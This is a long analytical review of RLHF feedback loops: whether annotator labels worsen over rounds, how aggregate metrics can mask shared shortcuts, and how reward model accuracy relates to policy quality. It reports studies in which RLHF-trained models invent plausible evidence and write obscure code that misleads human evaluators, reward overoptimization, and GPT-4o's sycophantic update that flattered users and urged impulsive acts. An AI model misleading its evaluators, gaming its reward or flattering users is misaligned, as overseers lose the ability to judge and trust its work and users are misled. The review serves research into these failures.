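Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied generators that retrain on whichever of their outputs people pick, as when users of an image generator choose one of four pictures and the chosen ones end up in later training data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, they proved that when people choose among very many outputs, $t$ rounds of retraining have the same effect as one RLHF run with $\beta = 1/t$. The analysis assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, yet the outputs converge on whatever scores highest. Mixing in original data at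 every round keeps the generator within a bounded distance of where it started.

The flaw therefore accumulates only if annotators prefer the flawed answer in more than half of mixed pairs and each round starts from the previous round's policy. If they prefer it less than half the time, the flaw becomes rarer each round. At 40%, its odds shrink by a factor of 2.25 each round, and its share falls from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2%.

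Declining annotation quality reinforces itself when annotators become more likely to prefer the flaw as it spreads. In the restarted version with exposure, nothing carries over from one policy to the next, but the flaw still climbs to about 43% because the annotators' preference for it increases. If their preference had stayed at its initial 59%, the flaw would have remained at 34%, so the feedback adds about nine percentage points.

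It levels off because each increase produces a smaller one. For the restarted version, an extra point of the flaw in one round leads to about $g$ extra points in the next, where

$$g = \frac{x(1-x)}{\beta\,p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{dp}{dx}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer the flawed answer, and $dp/dx$ is how fast it rises with the flaw's share. Near 43%, $g$ is about 0.43, so one extra point leads to 0.43 points, then 0.18, and the disturbance dies out. If $g$ were above 1, it would grow. The KL penalty also matters. With $\beta = 0.2$, the flaw's share in the restarted policy would hold at 61% if annotators kept preferring the flawed answer 59% of the time, but the same exposure effect raises the share to 98%.

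$p$ can rise even when annotators' tastes stay the same. In the length example above, they picked the worse answer 29% of the time when the quality gap was wide and 55% when it was narrow. A tolerable bias can therefore become harmful as the policy's answers converge in quality. A team that trains only on its latest labels would see the effect at once, while one that trains on all its labels would see the reward model respond more slowly. For direct preference optimization, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports using only the latest batches.

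If $p$ crosses one half as the flaw spreads, the outcome depends on how common the flaw is at the start. Suppose annotators prefer the flawed answer with probability $0.4 + 0.3x$ and each round continues from the last. They favor the flawed answer only when more than a third of answers have the flaw. Under this rule, a flaw that starts in 20% of answers dies out, while one that starts in 40% takes over.

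In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for generators that retrain on outputs people choose. In their model, people's preferences shift a fixed fraction of the way toward the average output after every round. Without outside data, any type of output can take over if it starts with a large enough share and people already prefer it strongly enough. If the developer mixes in enough fixed reference data, the system has a single stable outcome wherever it starts. The proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training data even when people are almost indifferent, but its bounds assume the worst case.

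They also ran the loop on an image generator with simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over when the users preferred cats. With 90% reference data, all ten categories stayed close to their original shares. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the generator's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still carried about 82% of the weight. Changing the speed of this shift did not alter the basic pattern. The airplanes took over mainly through accumulation, because the users had strongly preferred them from the start.

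## Has the loop been shown to feed itself?

None of the studies reviewed here demonstrated the full loop. To do so, a study would have to train a policy on people's labels of its answers, show that the same people make more mistakes when they label its new answers, and show that those mistakes make the next policy worse. One study measured how RLHF affects people's judgments but did not use those judgments for more training. Others ran several rounds but used a fixed program in place of the annotators.

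### Judging answers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Participants were paid more for correct decisions. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and none of them judged the same question twice.

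The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model fitted to earlier human judgments of such arguments, and a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

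| Setup | Rise in approval of answers | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The last column is the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Its increase after training therefore doesn't come from the trained model failing on harder questions. There were roughly 100 such questions per task, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten points. The paper's abstract gives the increases in this rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage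 points.

Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they worked at least as hard as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, by contrast, the researchers suspected annotators of saving time.

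The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch than the original model's. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more plausible and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

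Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. Most of the effect therefore came from training against a flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators judged single answers, whereas annotators usually compare two. To connect the two tasks, suppose an annotator approves of right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, independently, and tosses a coin when approving of both or neither. The annotator then picks the right answer over the wrong one with probability

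$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A 24-point rise in $b$ would make labels 12 points less accurate if $a$ stayed the same, and would do no harm if $a$ rose by the same amount. If half of the answers are right, the error rate in comparisons equals the error rate on single answers, so the 58.5% in the first row would mean that annotators chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. In the toy model, a flaw spreads once annotators prefer the flawed answer in more than half of mixed pairs, so at this rate it would spread.

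That last step is an extrapolation. The researchers trained one policy in each setup and measured how it affected the evaluators' judgments. They never trained another policy on those judgments, so they did not measure how the worse judgments would affect it.

### The missing stories

Three other researchers who had planned to build on this experiment found problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), although the stories average about 5,000. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and in roughly 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer.

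The reward model was not given the story. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper also lists the task-specific version's inputs as only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer with its argument. Such a reward model can learn which arguments sound convincing, but it can't check them against the story. If the policy can't find the answer either, it can gain little reward except by sounding convincing. When the critics reproduced the training, their policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

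They then fixed the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas the original policy had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The critics also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The change of model or prompts also affected the outcome, but the critics didn't test the two separately.

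On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics didn't rerun that task or the other reading setup, or repeat the human study. Their repaired policy was still wrong on nearly 30% of questions, and nobody has measured how often people would approve of those wrong answers.

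The original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They said they had withheld the story to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long article, and had never prompted or trained the models to deceive people. They added that training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies, unlike the largest labs, can't afford to train on long ones. They agreed that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

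Their defense of the reward model is reasonable, because a reward model fitted to hurried annotators may also learn to ignore facts the annotators didn't check. The defense is weaker for the policy, because annotators' lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that answers the question. The experiment still shows that a policy trained on a reward that ignores the facts can mislead people who have access to them. But the 24-point rise is a poor estimate for a project where both models receive the whole prompt.

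### Fresh labels helped at Anthropic

If each round of training made labels much worse, labels on the newest policy's answers should soon stop being useful. In an early test by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, such labels clearly helped. Crowdworkers preferred models the team updated weekly to models trained on a fixed dataset. Because the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, the team ran a controlled comparison.

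It trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One policy's data came entirely from the earliest models. The other policy's data was an equal mix of comparisons from those models, from answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The newer comparisons were harder to predict, but the reward model evidently learned something from them that it wouldn't have learned from more of the old ones.

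Crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels, so if the models had learned a habit the workers shared, it would have counted as an improvement. An outside test could have helped detect this. Bai and colleagues did find that RLHF made their large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the models in that test had trained only on the fixed dataset. The team also judged its newer data to be of higher quality, but it relied on its own reward model to make that judgment.

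As the weekly policies trained, crowdworkers' preferences for them didn't match the reward models' predictions. The team attributed much of this mismatch to the policies' answers moving away from the reward models' training data, the problem fresh labels are meant to fix. Since only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, the experiment supports adding new labels rather than replacing the old ones.

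### Four rounds with sound labels

Wolf and colleagues removed the uncertainty about annotators by simulating them. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the policy trained against it. The researchers repeated nearly every variant eight times with different random seeds.

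In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point overoptimized badly, and their true score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive score even at that distance. The smaller reward model had come closer to the gold one on the kinds of answers the policies now wrote. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained in every variant.

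Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked best, partly because there were more of them. By the fourth round, the combined set had four times as many labels as the newest batch. When the researchers sampled from all rounds but kept the total number of labels fixed, the result was only slightly better than using the newest batch.

Sound labels didn't always repair a damaged policy. Policies that started each round from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A policy that writes nearly the same answer every time gives the next reward model few better alternatives to reinforce. An intermediate method, which moved the starting point only part of the way toward the latest policy, improved over the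 rounds but couldn't repair the worst cases.

These results are good evidence that repeated labeling helps when the labels stay reliable. The gold model scored fourth-round answers by the same standard as first-round ones, so whenever the policy produced an answer that the smaller reward model overrated, the next batch of labels could correct the mistake. Annotators who can't see the mistake won't correct it.

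The advantage of combining all the labels might also change if quality fell over time. Suppose four equal batches are 85%, 80%, 70% and 55% accurate. The combined set is 72.5% accurate, well above the last batch. But the early labels cover early answers. If the policy first learns to invent plausible statistics in the third round, the first two batches contain almost no examples of that flaw, so the reward model has to learn about it from the two less accurate batches. The average would then overstate how much protection the early labels give. Wolf and colleagues kept label quality constant, so they didn't test this.

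Gauthier and colleagues found a similar benefit from old data in a small numerical simulation. They added five new samples in each of 4,000 iterations. When the reward model trained only on the most recent 50 samples, the policy settled on answers of low true quality, and extending this to 500 didn't reliably help. When the reward model trained on the full history, the policy came close to the best possible result. The researchers explain that by the time the reward model has corrected one overrated region, the policy has already moved to another. Discarding old samples probably made this worse because the reward model could lose its earlier corrections.

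They also tested the loop on a 1-billion-parameter language model over 500 iterations, comparing standard training with a version that discounts answers the reward model currently overrates. An AI judge compared the two models' answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Ignoring ties, it chose the corrected model's answers 63% of the time when the correction used the simulated annotator's own preferences, and 55% when the correction estimated the overrating from changes in the reward model.

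This experiment comes closest to a self-reinforcing loop among the multi-round experiments. But the simulated annotator was a frozen language model that favored answers that were more predictable to it, which is a crude substitute for human judgment. Because the annotator's standard never changed, the reinforcement took place between the policy and the reward model.

### Retraining on the outputs that people choose

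Mathematical work on self-consuming models, which retrain on their own outputs, allows the people to change too. In the fixed-preference analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, the expected reward rises even though the generator never sees a score or a rejected output. Wei and colleagues let preferences move as well, with one equation for the generator and another for the people:

$$G_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,G_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,G_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

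$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\big(\bar{\varphi}(G_{t+1}) - w_t\big)$$

In the first equation, $G_t(x)$ is how often the generator produces output $x$ in round $t$, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which people's choices raise or lower that frequency. A fraction $\eta$ of the training data consists of chosen outputs, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution $G_{\text{ref}}$. In the second equation, $w_t$ describes the features that people currently prefer, and $\bar{\varphi}(G_{t+1})$ is the average of the features in the generator's new outputs. $\alpha$ sets how quickly people's preferences move toward those outputs.

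When $\eta = 1$, the two equations form a feedback loop. If $x$ becomes more common, people's preferences move toward its features, $H_t(x)$ rises, and $x$ becomes more common still. The mathematics can show when this leads one output to take over, but it is not evidence that real annotators behave this way, because the second equation assumes they do.

The proof also gives little guidance on how much reference data a real project needs. Its limit on $\eta$ depends on how strongly people's choices follow their preferences. At the strength used in the image experiment, the limit is about one chosen image in ten billion training images, far below the 10% that was stable in practice. Wei and colleagues even designed reference data to favor four protected categories of image, and kept each category above its 8% target for 20 rounds when 67% of the training images were chosen ones.

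These equations don't represent quality. A generator that produces only airplanes for people who have come to love airplanes is less varied, but its users aren't making mistakes. Annotators do make more mistakes as they get worse at spotting false statements, and modeling this would require a measure of truth separate from their preferences.

Repeated training can also become unstable when nobody's preferences change, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove. They study identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its best policy is

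$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{v(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $v(y)$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to an answer drawn at random from those the team samples for comparison. If the current policy supplies those answers, $v(y)$ changes whenever the policy does.

Annotators might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. Such circles can arise when annotators focus on different qualities in different pairs, such as clarity in one and completeness in another. If 90% of sampled answers are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, C wins about 76% of its comparisons, so training favors C. Once C is common, B wins most of its comparisons, and once B is common, A does.

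Chen and colleagues prove that such a cycle can continue indefinitely when each update is strong and most of the sampled answers come from the current policy. If annotators instead rank the answers consistently, the same settings can make the policy collapse onto the top answer. They also derive conditions under which the process settles, and find similar behavior in DPO. A reversal in which answers win from one round to the next therefore does not by itself show that annotators have changed.

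### Do labels change when people see the policy at work?

There is some direct evidence that seeing a policy in action changes people's preference labels. In a human study from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video of an agent's behavior significantly shifted the preferences people gave. The proposed explanation is that people judge behavior partly by what they believe the agent can do. Someone who expects a robot to fall on a steep shortcut may prefer the long way round, then change their mind after seeing the robot climb.

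A self-reinforcing loop needs exposure to the model to change how annotators label, but this exposure can also be useful. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* finds that training works better when annotators' beliefs match what the agent can do, and suggests showing them the current policy between batches of labels. A label that changes after exposure may therefore have become more accurate. Determining whether it became more or less accurate requires comparisons with answers whose quality is known from another source.

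An experiment could test the whole loop with three groups of annotators who have had the same training. The first would label each new policy's answers, and its labels would train the next policy. The second would do the same, but researchers would correct its labels before training on them. The third would spend the same hours labeling only the original model's answers. After each round, all three groups would judge the same pairs of answers, for which the better answer is already known. Some pairs would come from the original model and others from the first group's newest policy.

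If every group did worse on the new pairs, that would mean those answers were harder to judge. If the first group also did worse than the third on the old pairs, that would mean working with the changing policies had altered its judgment. And if, before any correction, the first group's labels on its own policies lost accuracy faster than the second group's did, that would mean the earlier bad labels had helped cause the later ones.

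This experiment wouldn't take an especially large amount of human work. Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours to test an original and a trained model in three setups, or roughly 25 hours per model in each setup. At that rate, testing three groups after each of five rounds would take about 375 hours, plus the time to label the training data.

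## Why can the aggregate metrics look healthy while labels get worse?

Few teams will run such an experiment in the middle of a project. Most watch a dashboard of aggregate metrics instead: the agreement rate, the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, the policy's average reward, its win rate against the previous policy, and the number of labels delivered each week. None of these compares a label with a known right answer. All but the last depend on the annotators' choices, either directly or through the reward model, so an error that every annotator makes can fail to show up in any of them.

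### One shortcut on the dashboard

In a hypothetical project, careful annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time and make errors independently. Two of them therefore agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of comparisons.

Then their deadlines get shorter. On the longest 40% of comparisons, every annotator stops checking the content and picks the answer with more headings, which is the better one 60% of the time. They judge the rest as carefully as before. Label accuracy falls from 75% to

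$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 69\%$$

but the agreement rate rises from 62.5% to

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.625 = 77.5\%$$

because annotators who count headings always reach the same verdict. Correcting for chance doesn't help, since kappa more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.55. A team that had just rewritten its instructions would probably conclude that the new version was clearer.

Agreement rises this much because everyone uses the shortcut on the same comparisons. If each annotator used it on a random 40% of their work, the labels would be just as bad, and agreement would reach only about 65% but still wouldn't fall. Sharing the shortcut also makes extra votes less useful, because a majority of three annotators is right 75% of the time, down from 84% when all three are careful.

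The reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly. Those labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. If the reward model is right with probability $q$, the labels are right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$m = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

A reward model that is right 80% of the time therefore scores only 65% against the careful annotators' labels, because their errors count against it. Suppose it learns the heading shortcut perfectly and is still right on 80% of the other comparisons. It matches every label in the first group and 65% of the labels in the second, so its measured accuracy rises to $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 79\%$. Its true accuracy falls to $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 72\%$.

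A perfect reward model would now score 69%, because 69% of the labels are correct. A team choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would reject the perfect one.

Teams compare the average reward with its value earlier in the same training run. Training is designed to raise this number, so it rises whether the policy is learning to be accurate or to add headings. It may rise faster when the policy learns to add headings, because a unanimous preference for headings supports a larger reward gap than a three-to-one preference for accuracy.

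For the win rate, annotators compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's. Suppose the new policy is actually worse, and careful annotators would prefer it only 40% of the time. But it has learned to add headings, and has more of them than its predecessor in 90% of pairs. Annotators who use the shortcut on 40% of comparisons would prefer it

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 60\%$$

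of the time. OpenAI's 96% win rate over human-written summaries in 2019 came from a comparison with this weakness.

A shortcut does change throughput directly. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, counting headings takes one, and annotators count headings for 40% of labels, the average time per label drops from 5 minutes to 3.4, and each annotator delivers 47% more labels an hour. But annotators also get faster with practice, and a manager who compares weekly deliveries with a target has little reason to question the increase.

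### When the metrics do fall

Random errors do show up on the dashboard. If the same annotators became careless and picked the better answer on 69% of all comparisons, with independent errors, both agreement and measured accuracy would drop. The table compares this case with the shortcut and with a mixture in which annotators use the shortcut on 10% of comparisons and are right on 70% of the rest.

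| Annotators | Agreement rate | Measured reward model accuracy | Label accuracy | True reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 62.5% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Shortcut on 40% | 77.5% | 79% | 69% | 72% |
| More random errors | 57% | 61% | 69% | 80% |
| Some of both | 62% | 66% | 69% | 78% |

A real team would see only the first two columns of figures. The third row assumes enough labels for the random errors to average out, so the reward model is as good as before. The dashboard would therefore cause the most alarm in this case, even though it does the least damage, and would look best in the most damaging case. In the last row, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the dashboard barely changes.

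Teams can easily explain away even a clear drop in accuracy, because answers become harder to tell apart as a policy improves. That was a reasonable explanation for Anthropic's falling reward model accuracy and for the growing share of "unsure" ratings at Meta, but more careless annotators would have had the same effects. A team that expects accuracy to fall as its model improves could miss a real decline in label quality for several rounds.

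### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

If the team could measure the reward model's true accuracy, the masking in the example would disappear, but that accuracy still wouldn't reliably predict how good the policy will be. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's test accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

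The size of this gap depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has reward models pick the one correct answer out of four in most of its subject areas. Its creators used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score on the benchmark and the quality of the answers it chose. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none.)

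*RewardBench 2* then trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO. Reward models with low scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they started from a different language model than the policy. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

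One reason is that a reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. If a reward model perfectly ranks the answers a policy is likely to write but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy learns very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward over these answers. Cutting $V$ to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound.

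To test this, they took their gold reward model and compressed its scores without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with others that ranked only about two-thirds of its answers correctly. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could then decline.

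Accuracy also depended on whose answers were used for testing. A reward model trained on other models' answers was right on 76% of such answers but only 59% of the policy's own. One trained on the policy's answers was right on 63% of other models' answers and 66% of the policy's own. The first would therefore have scored 13 points higher on a test built from other models' answers, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. A team that keeps an old test set to keep its accuracy figures comparable runs a similar risk, because its policy no longer writes those answers.

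Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this with a simplified policy in which training raises or lowers each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect. Neither does overrating a bad answer that still scores below average, because training continues to push it down.

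Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 but a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so training initially pushes the mediocre answer up about 18 times as hard as the best one. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, training pushes up only the best answer.

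By this reasoning, the heading shortcut is a harmful error because it overrates answers that the policy already writes fairly often and lifts them above the average. Accuracy gives each of these mistakes the same weight as a mistake about an answer the policy would never give.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with 13 public reward models each. They compared how well policy gains were predicted by ordinary accuracy and by versions that ignored or gave less weight to errors unlikely to do harm. Ignoring errors on answers that scored below the policy's average usually helped predict which policies would gain most, but every version's correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Both this study and the previous one measured true quality with a gold reward model, which may itself be biased.

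### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so researchers can see some of what accuracy scores don't show. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They matched the reference preferences almost equally often on three tests, scoring 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's human preference dataset. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The average reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

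To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each reward model's reasons matched a reference explanation. In their example, a user says they froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, the reasons failed the check for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59% of RRM-32B's.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test. The share of choices with both the right answer and the right reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which produced a policy that collapsed, and a single extreme case can dominate a correlation in a sample this small. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also within about three points of one another, so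 there was little variation in accuracy that could have predicted policy quality.

Training a reward model only to match labels can make its reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. This resembles the invented example, in which a reward model gains measured accuracy by learning a shortcut. However, worse reasons didn't lead to a worse policy here. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 59.4 on the outside tests, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained version. When the reward model also had to give the right reasons, the policy averaged 61.7.

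### Would an AI judge notice?

An AI judge looks like an independent check on the win rate, and it is cheaper than hiring a second group of annotators. But it can only expose a shared error if it doesn't make the same one. Lai and colleagues ran their check on general-purpose models as well as specialized reward models, with these results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Matched the human preference | Reasons mismatched, among those matches |
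|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

All seven models have similar figures in the first column. In the second, stronger models and models that reason at length generally do better, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better still. Gemini 3 Pro's result is inflated because it also wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them.

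A mismatched reason doesn't always indicate a bias, because there can be several good reasons to prefer an answer, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. The example with the bulleted list suggests one, though, since human annotators in the AlpacaFarm study also favored answers with lists.

The check would also miss errors in the human labels. On two of the three tests, Gemini 3 Pro received the preferred answer and wrote an explanation for it. If an annotator had chosen that answer for its layout, the model would probably have given a more substantive reason. On HelpSteer3, it summarized several annotators' written reviews. This is better, but a preference shared by all of them could have affected those reviews too.

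Teams often choose an AI judge by testing how well it matches their annotators, which can favor a judge that shares the annotators' bias. In the invented project, a judge that counted headings on the longest comparisons and was right on 80% of the rest would match 79% of the labels. A judge that ignored headings and was right on 80% of all comparisons would match only 61%. The team would pick the first judge, and its verdicts would then appear to confirm the annotators' labels.

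### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The feedback came from users, not paid annotators, but the company's metrics failed to show the problem for a similar reason.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

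Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior. The small number of users who then tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so the same kind of feedback had helped both to train the model and to approve it. If people tend to give flattering replies a thumbs-up, more flattery would improve the test results.

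Some of the expert testers who try out each OpenAI model before release said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not explicitly included it in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy either. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over a few people's impressions, a decision it later described as wrong.

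OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon noticed the exaggerated flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had realized something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

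Users' approval had helped the update pass, but user feedback also helped expose the problem within days. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, not whether they will be tired of the praise after a weekend or regret acting on it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

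OpenAI published no figures for the tests or for the weight of the new signal, and it said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The episode shows a well-resourced developer trusting metrics that shared a bias with its training signal, but it covered a single update, so it doesn't show feedback getting worse from one round to the next. In a labeling project, annotators see most of the answers, so there is no comparable crowd of outsiders to complain within days.

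## Which signals show the decline, and why do they arrive late?

To notice a decline, a team has to compare annotators' choices with something the annotators' current habits can't change, such as an expert's judgment or an earlier verdict on the same pair of answers. Of the eight checks compared in the table, some measure errors, while others only show that something has changed.

| Check | What it detects | What blinds it | Cost |
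|---|---|---|---|
| Experts relabel a random sample | Random and shared errors | Errors the experts also make; small samples | Many hours of expert time |
| Anchor comparisons | A change in which of two fixed sources annotators prefer | Features that neither source has | A share of every batch |
| Gold questions | Guessing and inattention | Annotators who recognize them; shortcuts that lead to the trusted answer | Writing and replacing questions |
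| Same annotator judges an item twice | Guessing and unstable criteria | Any consistent habit; memory of the first choice | One extra label per item |
| Time per item | Sudden skimming | Practice, idle time, waiting for a chatbot | Almost nothing |
| Results split by annotator and hiring cohort | A decline among some people that the average hides | Habits everyone shares; small groups | Records, plus items that several people judge |
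| Weight of length or formatting in choices | A growing shortcut | Features nobody measures; long answers that really are better | Almost nothing |
| Reward models fitted to old and new labels disagree | Any change in preferences that a model can learn | Random errors; changes in the prompts or answers | Extra training runs, then expert time |

Only expert relabeling measures accuracy on ordinary, current comparisons, and it is slow. In the invented project where a heading shortcut lowered label accuracy from 75% to 69%, even experts who never made mistakes would need to relabel about 880 comparisons from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At five minutes per comparison, that is 73 hours for each period. If the experts suspected that accuracy had fallen on long answers and sampled only the longest 40% of comparisons, where it fell from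 75% to 60%, they would need only about 150 from each period.

### Looking for shortcuts in existing labels

A team can look for a length shortcut without buying any new labels. To correct their win rates for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicts annotators' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and how their lengths compare:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,\log\frac{\text{length of }A}{\text{length of }B}$$

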